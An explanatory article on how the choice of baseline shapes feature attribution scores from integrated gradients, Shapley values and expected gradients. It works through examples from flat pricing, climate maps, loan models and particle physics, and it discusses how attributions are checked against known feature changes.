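# Choosing baselines for feature attribution and checking attributions against known feature changes

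## What an attribution measures and why it needs a baseline

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. The input is a list of numbers, called features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the columns of a loan application, or the vectors that represent the words in a sentence. An attribution method returns one score for each feature, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. People usually view the scores as a heatmap over an image or as a ranking of columns.

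*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), now a widely used method, partly as a debugging tool. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, IG scores showed that the name "charles" triggered the yes/no category. In a chemistry network, atoms with quite different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined its features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a higher-stakes use, in which researchers used attribution scores to judge which eligibility rules of a clinical trial had no effect on its measured survival benefit.

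We can only say how much a feature mattered by comparing it with a baseline. Suppose a model prices flats at 3,000 euros per square metre. For a flat of 80 square metres, the floor area adds 30,000 euros to the price compared with a flat of 70 square metres, subtracts 30,000 compared with one of 90, and adds 240,000 compared with one of zero. The model and the flat are the same in all three cases, and only the baseline changes. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) compare this to the speed of a car, which is defined only once the road is taken to be at rest.

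The reference input in such a comparison is the baseline. It has to be a complete input because a model cannot run with a value missing, so something must stand in for the absent feature. The problem of what absence means for such a model is called missingness, and it rarely has an obvious answer. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used IG to find the electrodes that matter to a depression detector, and ran it with two baselines, a signal of zeros and random noise. Having to choose is inconvenient but arguably useful because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out, an explicit baseline makes clear what question the attribution answers.

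### Where the plain gradient fails

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature moves slightly. It looks like a way round the whole problem, since computing it takes no baseline. For the flat it gives 3,000 euros per square metre, which is correct and useful. The trouble starts when the model is not a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single feature:

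$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a network has a single feature, x, and outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the output equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 from there on. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. Yet the gradient at 2 is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, a common variant, also gives 0.

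A network's output can saturate, meaning that it barely changes as the input keeps changing, and this happens even in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, for a series of blends from a baseline image to a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early in the series and then barely changes. The gradient at the photograph is taken in this flat part, so it can be small even for features that raised the score.

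The gradient is correct here, since moving x from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the output. But explaining why the output is 1 instead of 0 requires a different quantity.

### Integrated gradients

IG collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input, instead of taking a single one at the end. The score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(p(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad p(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$$

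Here F is one chosen output of the model, such as the score for one class, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and ∂ᵢF is the gradient of F with respect to feature i. The point p(α) lies a fraction α of the way along the straight line from baseline to input, with α running from 0 to 1. For images, moving along this line cross-fades the baseline into the input. The integral averages the gradient for feature i over the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. The attribution score is the product of the two.

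For the saturating model, the line passes through the points 2α. The model's slope is 1 for the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives IG = 1.

Economists know the formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, a 1974 rule for splitting a project's cost among participants according to their demands.

### What the axioms guarantee, and what they leave open

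Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms, properties they thought an attribution method should have. The most important is completeness, which means that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). To prove it, let g(α) be the model's output at the point α along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of the gradient times the distance travelled. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so a score of 0.3 means that the feature contributes 0.3 to the change in output. Cui and Fan note that DETR, a network that finds objects in images, still reports boxes and class scores when its input is entirely black. With a black baseline, the scores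 for such a network sum to the difference between its outputs for the actual image and the black one, rather than to its full output.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Completeness implies sensitivity, which the plain gradient can violate. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function never depends.

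Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores, so differences in wiring or training that leave the function unchanged cannot affect the scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, violate this property. Symmetry means that two features receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so neither scores higher because of its position in the feature list. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

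All of this holds for any baseline, so none of it helps to choose one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that multiplies two features and an input of (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG splits the credit evenly, (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the input, and IG gives (0, 1). Both sets of scores sum to 1 and satisfy every axiom above. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, but the output is exactly 0 at both baselines, so this doesn't help choose between them either.

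The uniqueness theorems don't help choose a baseline either. The 2017 paper claimed that IG is the only method of its kind to preserve symmetry, but other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give repaired versions that rest on different sets of axioms. In every version the baseline is given to the method, so the theorems only single out a rule for dividing the output difference that the baseline has already fixed.

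### Computing the integral and checking it

For most networks nobody can write the integral down in closed form, so practitioners replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\partial_i F\big(p(k/m)\big)$$

In the saturating model, one step uses only the gradient at the input, so the attribution is 0 again. Five steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 101 steps, it is 0.99.

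Completeness requires the exact scores to sum to F(x) − F(x′), so any gap is a sign of too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of that difference, and they advise adding steps until it does. The other axioms can't reveal too few steps, because *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that implementation invariance, symmetry and linearity hold exactly however coarse the sum. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the numerical error of the integral for the total.

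The completeness check tests only the total, so if one feature's score is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the gap will still be zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) compared approximate IG scores with exact ones for three image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures. Exact scores can be calculated because a ReLU network is linear in pieces, so its gradient is constant on each piece of the line from the baseline to the input, and adding up the pieces gives IG exactly. When the usual sum used as many steps as the recommended completeness check called for, the mean relative error was 24, 25 and 45 per cent for the three classifiers. Getting reliably within 5 per cent of the exact scores took about 137 to 269 steps on average, or 92 to 223 with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at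 the two ends of each step.

A sensible second check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, reports the correlation between scores at m and 2m steps alongside the completeness gap. The number of steps required varies widely between models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three families of language models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026), also on language models, used 512 points for 123 of its reference prompts and 2,048 for the remaining five. Feng and colleagues avoid the issue by building a network entirely from polynomials, for which a small fixed number of points gives the exact integral, but this doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing model.

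Passing both checks is evidence about arithmetic only. A badly chosen baseline converges as well as a good one.

### Shapley values

The main method related to IG is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. IG moves all features from baseline to input together, whereas the Shapley value is computed by switching them one at a time. Starting at the baseline, we set one feature to its value in the input, record how much the output changes, then switch the next, until every feature has its input value. The size of each change depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As with IG, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), and the method needs something to stand for an absent feature.

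Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), to show that IG and the Shapley value can disagree. IG follows the straight line of points (α, 3α) from the baseline to the input. Because x₁ is always the smaller feature on this line, the output depends only on x₁, and IG gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can switch from their baseline values to their input values. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises to 1 when x₂ follows, so x₂ gets the credit. If x₂ switches first, x₁ gets the credit. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

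IG gives x₁ all the credit because it is the bottleneck, while Shapley values split the credit because neither feature raises the output without the other. The symmetry axiom doesn't settle which is right, because the two features have different values in the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their practical objections to Shapley values are stronger. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, which can be switched in far too many orders to evaluate them all, so only sampling is feasible. The switching also runs the model on mixtures of input and baseline, here (1, 0) and (0, 3), which for real data may be off-distribution, or unlike anything in training.

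### Why attributions need a ground truth

A ground-truth attribution is a set of scores that an evaluator knows independently of the method being tested, either by building the data or model to have those scores or by relying on measurements. Evaluators need one because a method that satisfies the axioms can still give scores that are an unreliable guide to what the model does.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the scores of a complete and linear method, such as IG or Shapley values, may be no better than random guessing for telling whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. This is because a score depends on the model's behaviour all the way from the input to a distant baseline. Changing the model far from the input can therefore produce any score, even if its behaviour near the input stays the same.

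The theorem covers worst cases, which may not matter for real networks, so they also ran an experiment. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets, changed one feature in copies of test inputs by up to 10 per cent of its range, and recorded how the output changed. IG and SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, were close to guessing when used to predict these changes. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

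Ground truth can also reveal faults in the path. In some molecules in *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for testing attributions, slightly blended atoms disturb the network's activations for neighbouring atoms. The disturbance reaches the output, and the gradient spikes at a point that is not a real molecule. The resulting IG scores are unfaithful, but checking completeness does not detect this.

A ground truth also depends on a choice of comparison. In the saturating model, a small nudge at x = 2 changes the output by 0, while resetting x to 0 lowers it by 1. Both measurements are correct, but IG with a baseline of 0 matches only the reset. Evaluators therefore need to decide which change the user cares about before they can judge whether the method works.

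## Fixed baselines and what each one assumes

Choosing a baseline starts with writing down the comparison to explain, in the form "why is the output this, as opposed to that?" The baseline supplies the "that". People who think they have avoided choosing a baseline have usually used zero. For example, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that treating each feature's contribution in a linear model, such as the one for flat prices, as its weight times its value assumes a baseline of zero.

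### One temperature map, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters with a small climate network. The network takes a simulated map of one year's average temperatures at 10,512 grid points and predicts the global mean temperature for that year, averaged over many simulations so that natural fluctuations such as El Niño cancel out. On test data, its predictions were off by 0.068°C on average. For a simulated map of 2022, it predicted 15.4°C, and the researchers explained that prediction with four baselines.

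| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
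| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the attributions explain why the Earth is not at freezing point, which is mostly because the tropics are warm. The second row shows how the network detects global warming. There the Himalayas matter a great deal, although they hardly stand out against zero. The polar regions get little credit despite warming strongly, and the researchers suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable indicator. In the third row, the scores do not highlight the strong El Niño pattern in the Pacific on the 2025 map, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore such fluctuations.

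The researchers repeated this with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, and got almost the same maps as with IG whenever the two methods shared a baseline. They think this is because the network is small and nearly linear, so the agreement may not hold for larger networks. But it does mean that two attribution methods can only be compared fairly if both use the same baseline.

An output of zero is not neutral in this model, because 0°C is a temperature like any other. Mamalakis and colleagues think baselines are easier to choose for classifiers, because the classes already provide the comparison and one baseline without information should be enough. It is still unclear which input has no information, and the candidates below differ on this.

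### Zero, and what it hides

The all-zero input is the most common baseline. For an image whose pixel values start at 0, it is a black picture. Attributions then measure what the whole content of the input added, compared with nothing. This suits data in which zero means that nothing is there. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* gives photographs as the natural case, since near-zero pixels are often plain background. Some methods, such as multiplying the gradient by the input, amount to a comparison with zero even though the user never sets a baseline.

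The main weakness of a zero baseline comes from the IG formula, which multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of 0, however strongly the model responds to it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dying, but with a zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of 0 despite the high predicted risk.

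Suppose the predicted risk is 1 at a blood sugar of 0, falls steadily to 0 at 70 mg/dL, and stays there. For a patient whose blood sugar is 0, a baseline of 0 gives blood sugar a score of 0, because the risk is the same at the input and the baseline. This score still satisfies completeness. With a baseline of 90, a normal level, blood sugar gets a score of 1, the full difference in risk. The zero baseline also gives odd results for healthy people, since a patient at 90 gets a score of −1, a large credit for not having dangerously low blood sugar.

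In images the same thing happens to colours. A killer whale is mostly black, and against a black baseline its black pixels all score 0, so the heatmap leaves out much of the animal. With a white baseline the white patches would score 0 instead, and any other single colour does the same to pixels that match it. The inventors of IG knew this and regarded it as correct, since a missing feature should get no credit. But a pixel value of 0 can mean either that nothing is there or that something black is there, and the formula treats the two alike.

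Tabular data has the same problem. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) note in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that if a column records presence as 1 and absence as 0, a zero baseline can never assign any attribution to absence. If a loan model relied heavily on an applicant having no previous defaults, the scores would not show it.

Other baselines can credit a feature whose value is zero, but the result may look strange. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes a model that predicted an income above $50,000 for someone with no capital gains. With the baseline values of SAGE, an earlier Shapley-based method, the zero capital gain got a large positive score. The paper treats this as an error because having no capital gains shouldn't point to a high income. That suspicion is reasonable, but it relies on people's expectations about income,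 and the model may have learned a different relationship.

### The original advice and the case for zero

Sundararajan and colleagues say that the model's output at the baseline should be near zero. They also say that the baseline should contain no signal, so that the scores reflect the input and not the baseline.

The first rule, that the baseline should have a near-zero score, is ambiguous. Mamalakis and colleagues read it as requiring an input at which all classes are equally likely. Each class then has a probability of 0.001 if there are 1,000 classes, but 0.5 if there are only two, which isn't near zero. The rule also excludes very few inputs when a classifier has many classes, since even a photograph of a dog has a near-zero score for "killer whale".

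Cui and Fan reject the first rule and argue that the input alone should determine the baseline. They think the rule seemed workable only because IG was mostly used on classifiers, whose final softmax step turns raw scores into probabilities, most of them close to zero. An object detector such as DETR also outputs box coordinates, and no known input sets all of these to zero. They say it is almost impossible to work backwards from a deep network's desired output to an input that produces it.

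They allow any input as the baseline, as long as the user reads the scores as explaining a difference from it. When the aim is simply to explain one image, though, they always use the all-zero input. They argue that both people and models take in an image through its pixel values, which start from zero, and that when we describe a picture, we implicitly compare it with a black one.

They are right about the near-zero rule, because a box coordinate, like a temperature, has no neutral value. This means the output can't determine the baseline, but it gives no reason to prefer zero to any other input. Their experiments don't give a reason either. They measured how far the scores fell short of completeness on 1,194 photographs, always with a zero baseline, but completeness holds for every baseline given enough steps.

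The meaning of a zero input depends on the units, which also weakens the argument that zero is natural for models. If someone converted the climate maps to kelvin and adjusted the network to match, every prediction would stay the same, but a zero input would now mean −273°C everywhere, and all the scores would change. The units matter for images too. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, rescaled images of handwritten digits so that pixel values ran from −0.42 (black) to 2.82, which made the zero input dark grey.

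Tan also repeated an earlier test that shifts all pixel values by a constant and corrects the network's first layer so that its outputs don't change. IG's heatmap changed after the shift when the baseline stayed at zero, but not when the baseline was the darkest value in the image, which shifts with the data. These results don't rule out black as a baseline for photographs, but the reason for choosing it has to be that black means "nothing there" in them.

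### The feature mean

The mean baseline sets each feature to its average over the training data. The scores then show which departures from the average mattered, and Mamalakis and colleagues consider this very informative for scientists. The mean baseline works well for quantities such as temperature or blood pressure, where the average is an ordinary value, and it would also have shown that the fatal blood sugar level mattered.

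Many researchers standardise their features before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero and the mean are then the same input, so one paper's "zero baseline" can be the same as another's mean baseline. With this baseline, a feature gets zero attribution when it is at its mean, rather than when its original value is zero. For example, a patient's exactly average blood pressure gets zero attribution even if the model treats it as a good sign.

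A more serious problem is that the average of many real inputs may itself be unrealistic. The average flat might have 2.4 bedrooms, and the average of thousands of photographs is a brownish blur. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* examines this problem using Lorenz-63, a set of three equations from 1963 that is a standard example of chaos. Its state moves around a butterfly-shaped region, switching unpredictably between the two lobes. The researchers trained a network to forecast the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect.

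This system never visits the all-zero state, so a comparison with zero explains the difference from an impossible state. The mean lies between the lobes. When the researchers used it as the IG baseline, the two lobes looked roughly alike on a map of the scores, and all three variables seemed unimportant near the centre. They then used a real but extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, and the scores were close to zero on much of the left lobe and grew towards the right one.

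The researchers compared the two maps only by eye, but the pattern matches the formula. Scores tend to be larger where the input is further from the baseline, so a variable can look important mainly because its value is unusual compared with the baseline. They regard neither map as wrong, since the two address different questions. They advise choosing a baseline from states that really occur and reporting it. In weather forecasting, the baseline could be the normal conditions for the date, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast from slightly different starting conditions.

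### Blur, noise and the farthest image

For images, a blurred copy of the input is a popular alternative. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and a width setting determines how far the averaging reaches. Comparing the input with this baseline measures what the fine detail added to the output. This matches the common intuition that a blurred photograph is missing information because we can't make things out in it.

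With a blurred baseline, a pixel that looks like its neighbours gets little credit because blurring hardly changes it. The heatmap therefore favours edges and textures over smooth areas. This suits a bird species classifier that relies on plumage but is misleading for one that relies on the colour of the sky. The blur width also matters, because a slight blur leaves the object recognisable, while an extreme one approaches a single colour, and pixels close to that colour get little credit.

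Blur can still do well on standard measures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tried three baselines for IG on 500 photographs with the classifier ResNet18. On DiffID, a score for heatmaps where higher is better, IG got 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an image of the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Changing only the baseline from zero to blur nearly doubled the score, but DiffID doesn't measure whether the user wanted to ask about fine detail.

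Random noise baselines come in several versions that are easy to confuse. Uniform noise draws each pixel at random from the valid range. One kind of Gaussian noise adds random changes to the input, so the baseline stays close to the input if the changes are small. Another kind is generated independently of the input and matches only the mean and spread of the training data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used this last kind for brain recordings. A baseline of zeros represents no signal, whereas this noise has realistic overall values but no meaningful pattern over time. The noise is therefore suited to testing what the timing of the signal contributed.

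With a noise baseline, a pixel gets little credit if the noise happens to be close to its value. For a mid-grey pixel, a uniform draw falls within 5 per cent of the range on either side one time in ten. A second draw would affect different pixels. Averaging over many draws reduces the problem, but the baseline is then a distribution rather than a single input.

The maximum-distance baseline removes the blind spot by setting each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is further away, so dark pixels become white and light ones become black. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range. However, the baseline is a harsh negative of the input in which the outline of the object is still visible. The scores reflect the difference between the outputs for the input and for that negative, which is seldom the comparison people want. The baseline may have some use as a check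 on whether a blind spot is hiding part of an object. For tables, Izzo and colleagues describe a version that uses the most distant row in the dataset. That row is real, but it may differ from the input in every feature.

### Baselines at which the model is undecided

Zero, blur and noise baselines all look uninformative to a person. Tan distinguishes between inputs that are uninformative to people, relative to the data, and to the model. A black image looks uninformative to a person, but it is a perfect example of one class for a classifier that sorts black images from white ones.

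Tan's alternative is the maximum-entropy baseline. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here p_c is the probability of class c. H is largest when all classes are equally likely and 0 when one class has probability 1. To find the baseline, Tan starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise H. The search needs to run only once per model, and the scores then show what moved the model's output from equal class probabilities to its actual prediction.

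Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only some features determined the label. With baselines that set every feature to the same value, IG identified those features best when that value was near the one where entropy peaked. For handwritten digits, the correct attributions are unknown, so Tan compared against a weighted vote of 17 explanation methods instead. The best baselines again tended to lie near the peak, though less closely. Agreement with other methods is also weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

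Tan then scored 11 baselines on three networks by deleting pixels. On a simple digit network, the maximum-entropy baseline came first with 0.321, against 0.272 for the zero baseline and 0.131 for maximum distance. On a second digit network, it scored 0.511, below the zero baseline's 0.531, but a version of it with one value for all pixels did best with 0.542. On ResNet18, Gaussian noise led with 0.451, just ahead of maximum entropy with 0.445. These mixed results do not strongly support the maximum-entropy baseline, especially since the test replaced deleted pixels with the maximum-entropy image, which should favour it.

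The search also doesn't keep the image realistic, so it can end at a pattern unlike anything in the training data, where the model's uncertain output may be an accident.

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) notes that with two classes, the maximum-entropy baseline is an input at which the model outputs 0.5. Izzo and colleagues had already proposed a more general version, in which the person using the model sets the threshold. They call an output neutral if the decision depends on whether the prediction is above or below it. If a bank lends only when the predicted chance of repayment is above 0.8, the neutral output is 0.8. Attributions measured from a baseline with that output explain why an applicant passed or failed, which is usually what the applicant wants to know.

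Many inputs produce the neutral output, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. For a model that passes a weighted sum of features through an increasing function, Izzo and colleagues set every feature that raises the output to its p-th percentile and every feature that lowers it to its (100 − p)-th. As p goes from 0 to 100, the output rises continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must equal the neutral value at some p.

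Suppose a loan model has two standardised, normally distributed features, income and debt, and the log-odds of repayment are income − debt − 0.5. For a threshold of 0.5, the baseline must have log-odds of 0, as it does at about the 60th percentile of income and the 40th of debt. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.8, the baseline moves to about the 83rd and 17th percentiles.

The choice among neutral inputs matters as much as neutrality. For example, an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0 has log-odds of 0.5. All three baselines below are exactly neutral for a threshold of 0.5.

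| Neutral baseline (income, debt) | How to find it | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, −0.25) | Matching percentiles | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | Closest neutral point to the applicant | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| (3, 2.5) | A rich applicant with heavy debts | −2 | +2.5 |

The scores add up to 0.5 in every row, but debt counts against the applicant in the first row and in their favour in the other two. The last row also shows that an undecided prediction doesn't mean the input lacks information. The rich applicant gets an undecided prediction because two strong pieces of evidence cancel out, while a blank form, which has no information, might get a confident one. This is why a single "uninformative" baseline doesn't settle the choice for classifiers, although Mamalakis and colleagues had hoped it would.

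For networks with several layers, Izzo and colleagues apply the percentile method backwards from the output, one layer at a time. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They tested the resulting baseline with Shapley values on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card clients. To see whether the scores ranked features well, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it got. The neutral baseline did best on the credit card data. On the artificial data it came third, behind zero and averaging over the training data. Its advantage is that it gives scores relative to a threshold someone cares about. The researchers left regression for later work, and a model like the climate network has no neutral output until a user chooses a threshold.

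Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend the kind of baseline in the second row of the loan table. They argue that the best baseline lies on the decision boundary, where a two-class model outputs 0.5. It should also lie within the range of the training data and be as close as possible to the input. The baseline therefore varies by input, much as a counterfactual baseline does. To find boundary points, their algorithm starts at a data point and steps towards a random training example of the class the model does not currently predict. The steps shrink as the output approaches 0.5, where the search stops.

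Tests of the boundary search used four artificial datasets. Two had two features, one had three, and one consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images of 5,290 pixels each, 53 of which carried information about the class. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.995 on a dataset of two spirals and 0.979 on the other three. For both two-feature datasets, the boundary points matched those from SplineCAM, which computes the boundary exactly, and this is good evidence that the search finds the boundary.

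There is much less evidence that such baselines give better attributions. The accuracies describe the classifiers, and the study compares attributions only in plots, without measuring their error. In those plots, the closest boundary point gave only positive scores, while distant baselines gave both positive and negative scores. The researchers take the mixed signs as evidence of corruption. But the shortest line from a straight boundary to the input runs along the gradient, so each feature's change has the same sign as its gradient, and their product can't be negative. That is why even the loan applicant's debt, which lowers the chance of repayment, got a positive score. Morasso and colleagues recognise that this hides information and advise looking at the average gradient and the change in each feature separately.

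They also warn that a straight line from a distant baseline may cross the boundary more than once and mix gradients from different parts of the boundary. The IG scores still add up to the full output difference in that case, but they describe a longer and less relevant path. Choosing a baseline close to the input is a sensible way to avoid this. Their other two conditions are harder to satisfy together, because a classifier that separates its classes well tends to put the boundary in the gap between them, where there are few training examples.

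## Averaging over many baselines

With any single baseline, features that match it get no credit. One remedy is to compare the input with many baselines and average the scores. A black pixel then gets credit from baselines where that pixel is lighter, even though it gets none from those where it is black. The set of baselines, with a weight for each, is called the baseline distribution.

### Expected gradients

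Running IG separately from every baseline is expensive. With 200 baselines and 300 steps each, explaining one input takes 60,000 gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced a cheaper version called expected gradients. They wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalise an image classifier for giving neighbouring pixels very different scores, so they needed attributions at every training step. IG already averages gradients over the line from baseline to input. They merged that average with the average over baselines:

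$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\Big]$$

Here D is the baseline distribution, and U(0,1) means that α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To estimate the formula, draw a baseline from D and a value of α, blend the baseline and the input in that proportion, and compute the gradient at the blend. Multiply each feature's gradient by the feature's difference from its baseline value. Then repeat with a new baseline and α, and average the results.

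One draw per example is enough in training, because the errors average out over thousands of steps. Explaining a finished model takes more draws. Erion and colleagues used 100 for their heatmaps, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500.

Expected gradients satisfy an averaged form of completeness, in which the attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. That average generally differs from the output at the mean baseline, so expected gradients and IG with a mean baseline can have different totals.

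Drawing baselines and α at random makes the estimate converge more slowly. For example, the output of the saturating model from earlier stops rising at x = 1. If the input is 2, and half the baselines are 0 and half are 1, IG gives a score of 1 from baseline 0 and 0 from baseline 1, so the correct average is 0.5. A single draw gives 2 a quarter of the time, when the baseline is 0 and α is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. After 100 draws the typical error is about 0.09, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 7,500 draws. IG from baseline 0 alone was within 0.01 after 101 evenly spaced steps. Halving the error takes four times as many random draws, but roughly twice as many evenly spaced steps. Even for a linear model, where IG needs only one gradient, the estimate depends on which baselines are drawn.

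Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmark scores, using artificial data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, mostly by less than 5 per cent. The researchers report a very small p-value, but their test treats the scores as independent, although they are all variations on one procedure of keeping or removing the top-ranked features. The result is consistent with a small advantage for expected gradients, but it is weak evidence of how the methods compare on other data.

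### Which inputs to average over

Averaging requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single one, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the question of whether this only postpones the problem. To some extent it does, because changing the reference set in expected gradients can change the attributions as much as changing the baseline in IG.

The baselines are usually the whole training set or a random sample of it. They are therefore real inputs, and the scores account for the difference between this output and the model's average output. This is a reasonable default, but the scores depend on the make-up of the data. If half the training images show dogs, half of the comparisons for a photograph of a dog are with other dogs, and features that all dogs share lose much of their credit.

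Restricting the references to one group avoids this. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) did this in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, for a network that looks for a hypothetical heavy quark in simulated particle collisions. The network separates "signal" events, in which a pair of these quarks appears, from ten kinds of background event that known physics produces. Zero is a poor baseline here because some features can never be zero, and an angle of zero is just a particular direction. The physicists wanted to know what sets signal apart from background, so they used 20 events from each background process as baselines and averaged IG over all 200, once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to how often each process occurs in the collider.

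To compare the rankings, they retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. With up to about 15 features, both averaged baselines gave higher accuracy and better sensitivity to the signal than the zero baseline. Weighting by frequency was slightly better than equal weighting. It also ranked the particle jets' masses lower, an improvement because those masses hardly differ between signal and background.

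This is good evidence that background events are a better reference than zero for finding useful features. It is weaker evidence about which features the original network used, because a retrained network can use features that the first one did not. When the physicists instead removed features from the original network, they found no clear pattern, probably because many of the features overlap.

If the baselines are instead noisy copies of the input, the scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output for those copies. In a linear model, the upward and downward changes cancel and every score is zero. Floor area would therefore get no credit in the model that adds 3,000 euros per square metre. Scores from these baselines can only reflect the model's nonlinearity near the input.

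SmoothGrad, a popular method for making heatmaps less speckled, resembles expected gradients because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. One variant multiplies each gradient by the noisy input, where expected gradients would multiply it by the noise. In a linear model, this variant gives each feature's weight times its value, which is the attribution for a zero baseline. The two formulas measure unrelated things, although they differ only in what they multiply the gradient by and where they take it.

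### Keeping only neutral references

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes averaging only over real inputs for which the model's prediction is close to neutral. The neutral level is the model's average prediction, though a decision threshold can be used instead. The simplest procedure is to choose a sample size, take that many training examples with predictions nearest the neutral level, and then shift this window of predictions slightly until the sample's average prediction is as close to neutral as possible. Hentschel proposes this for Shapley values, but the same idea applies to IG.

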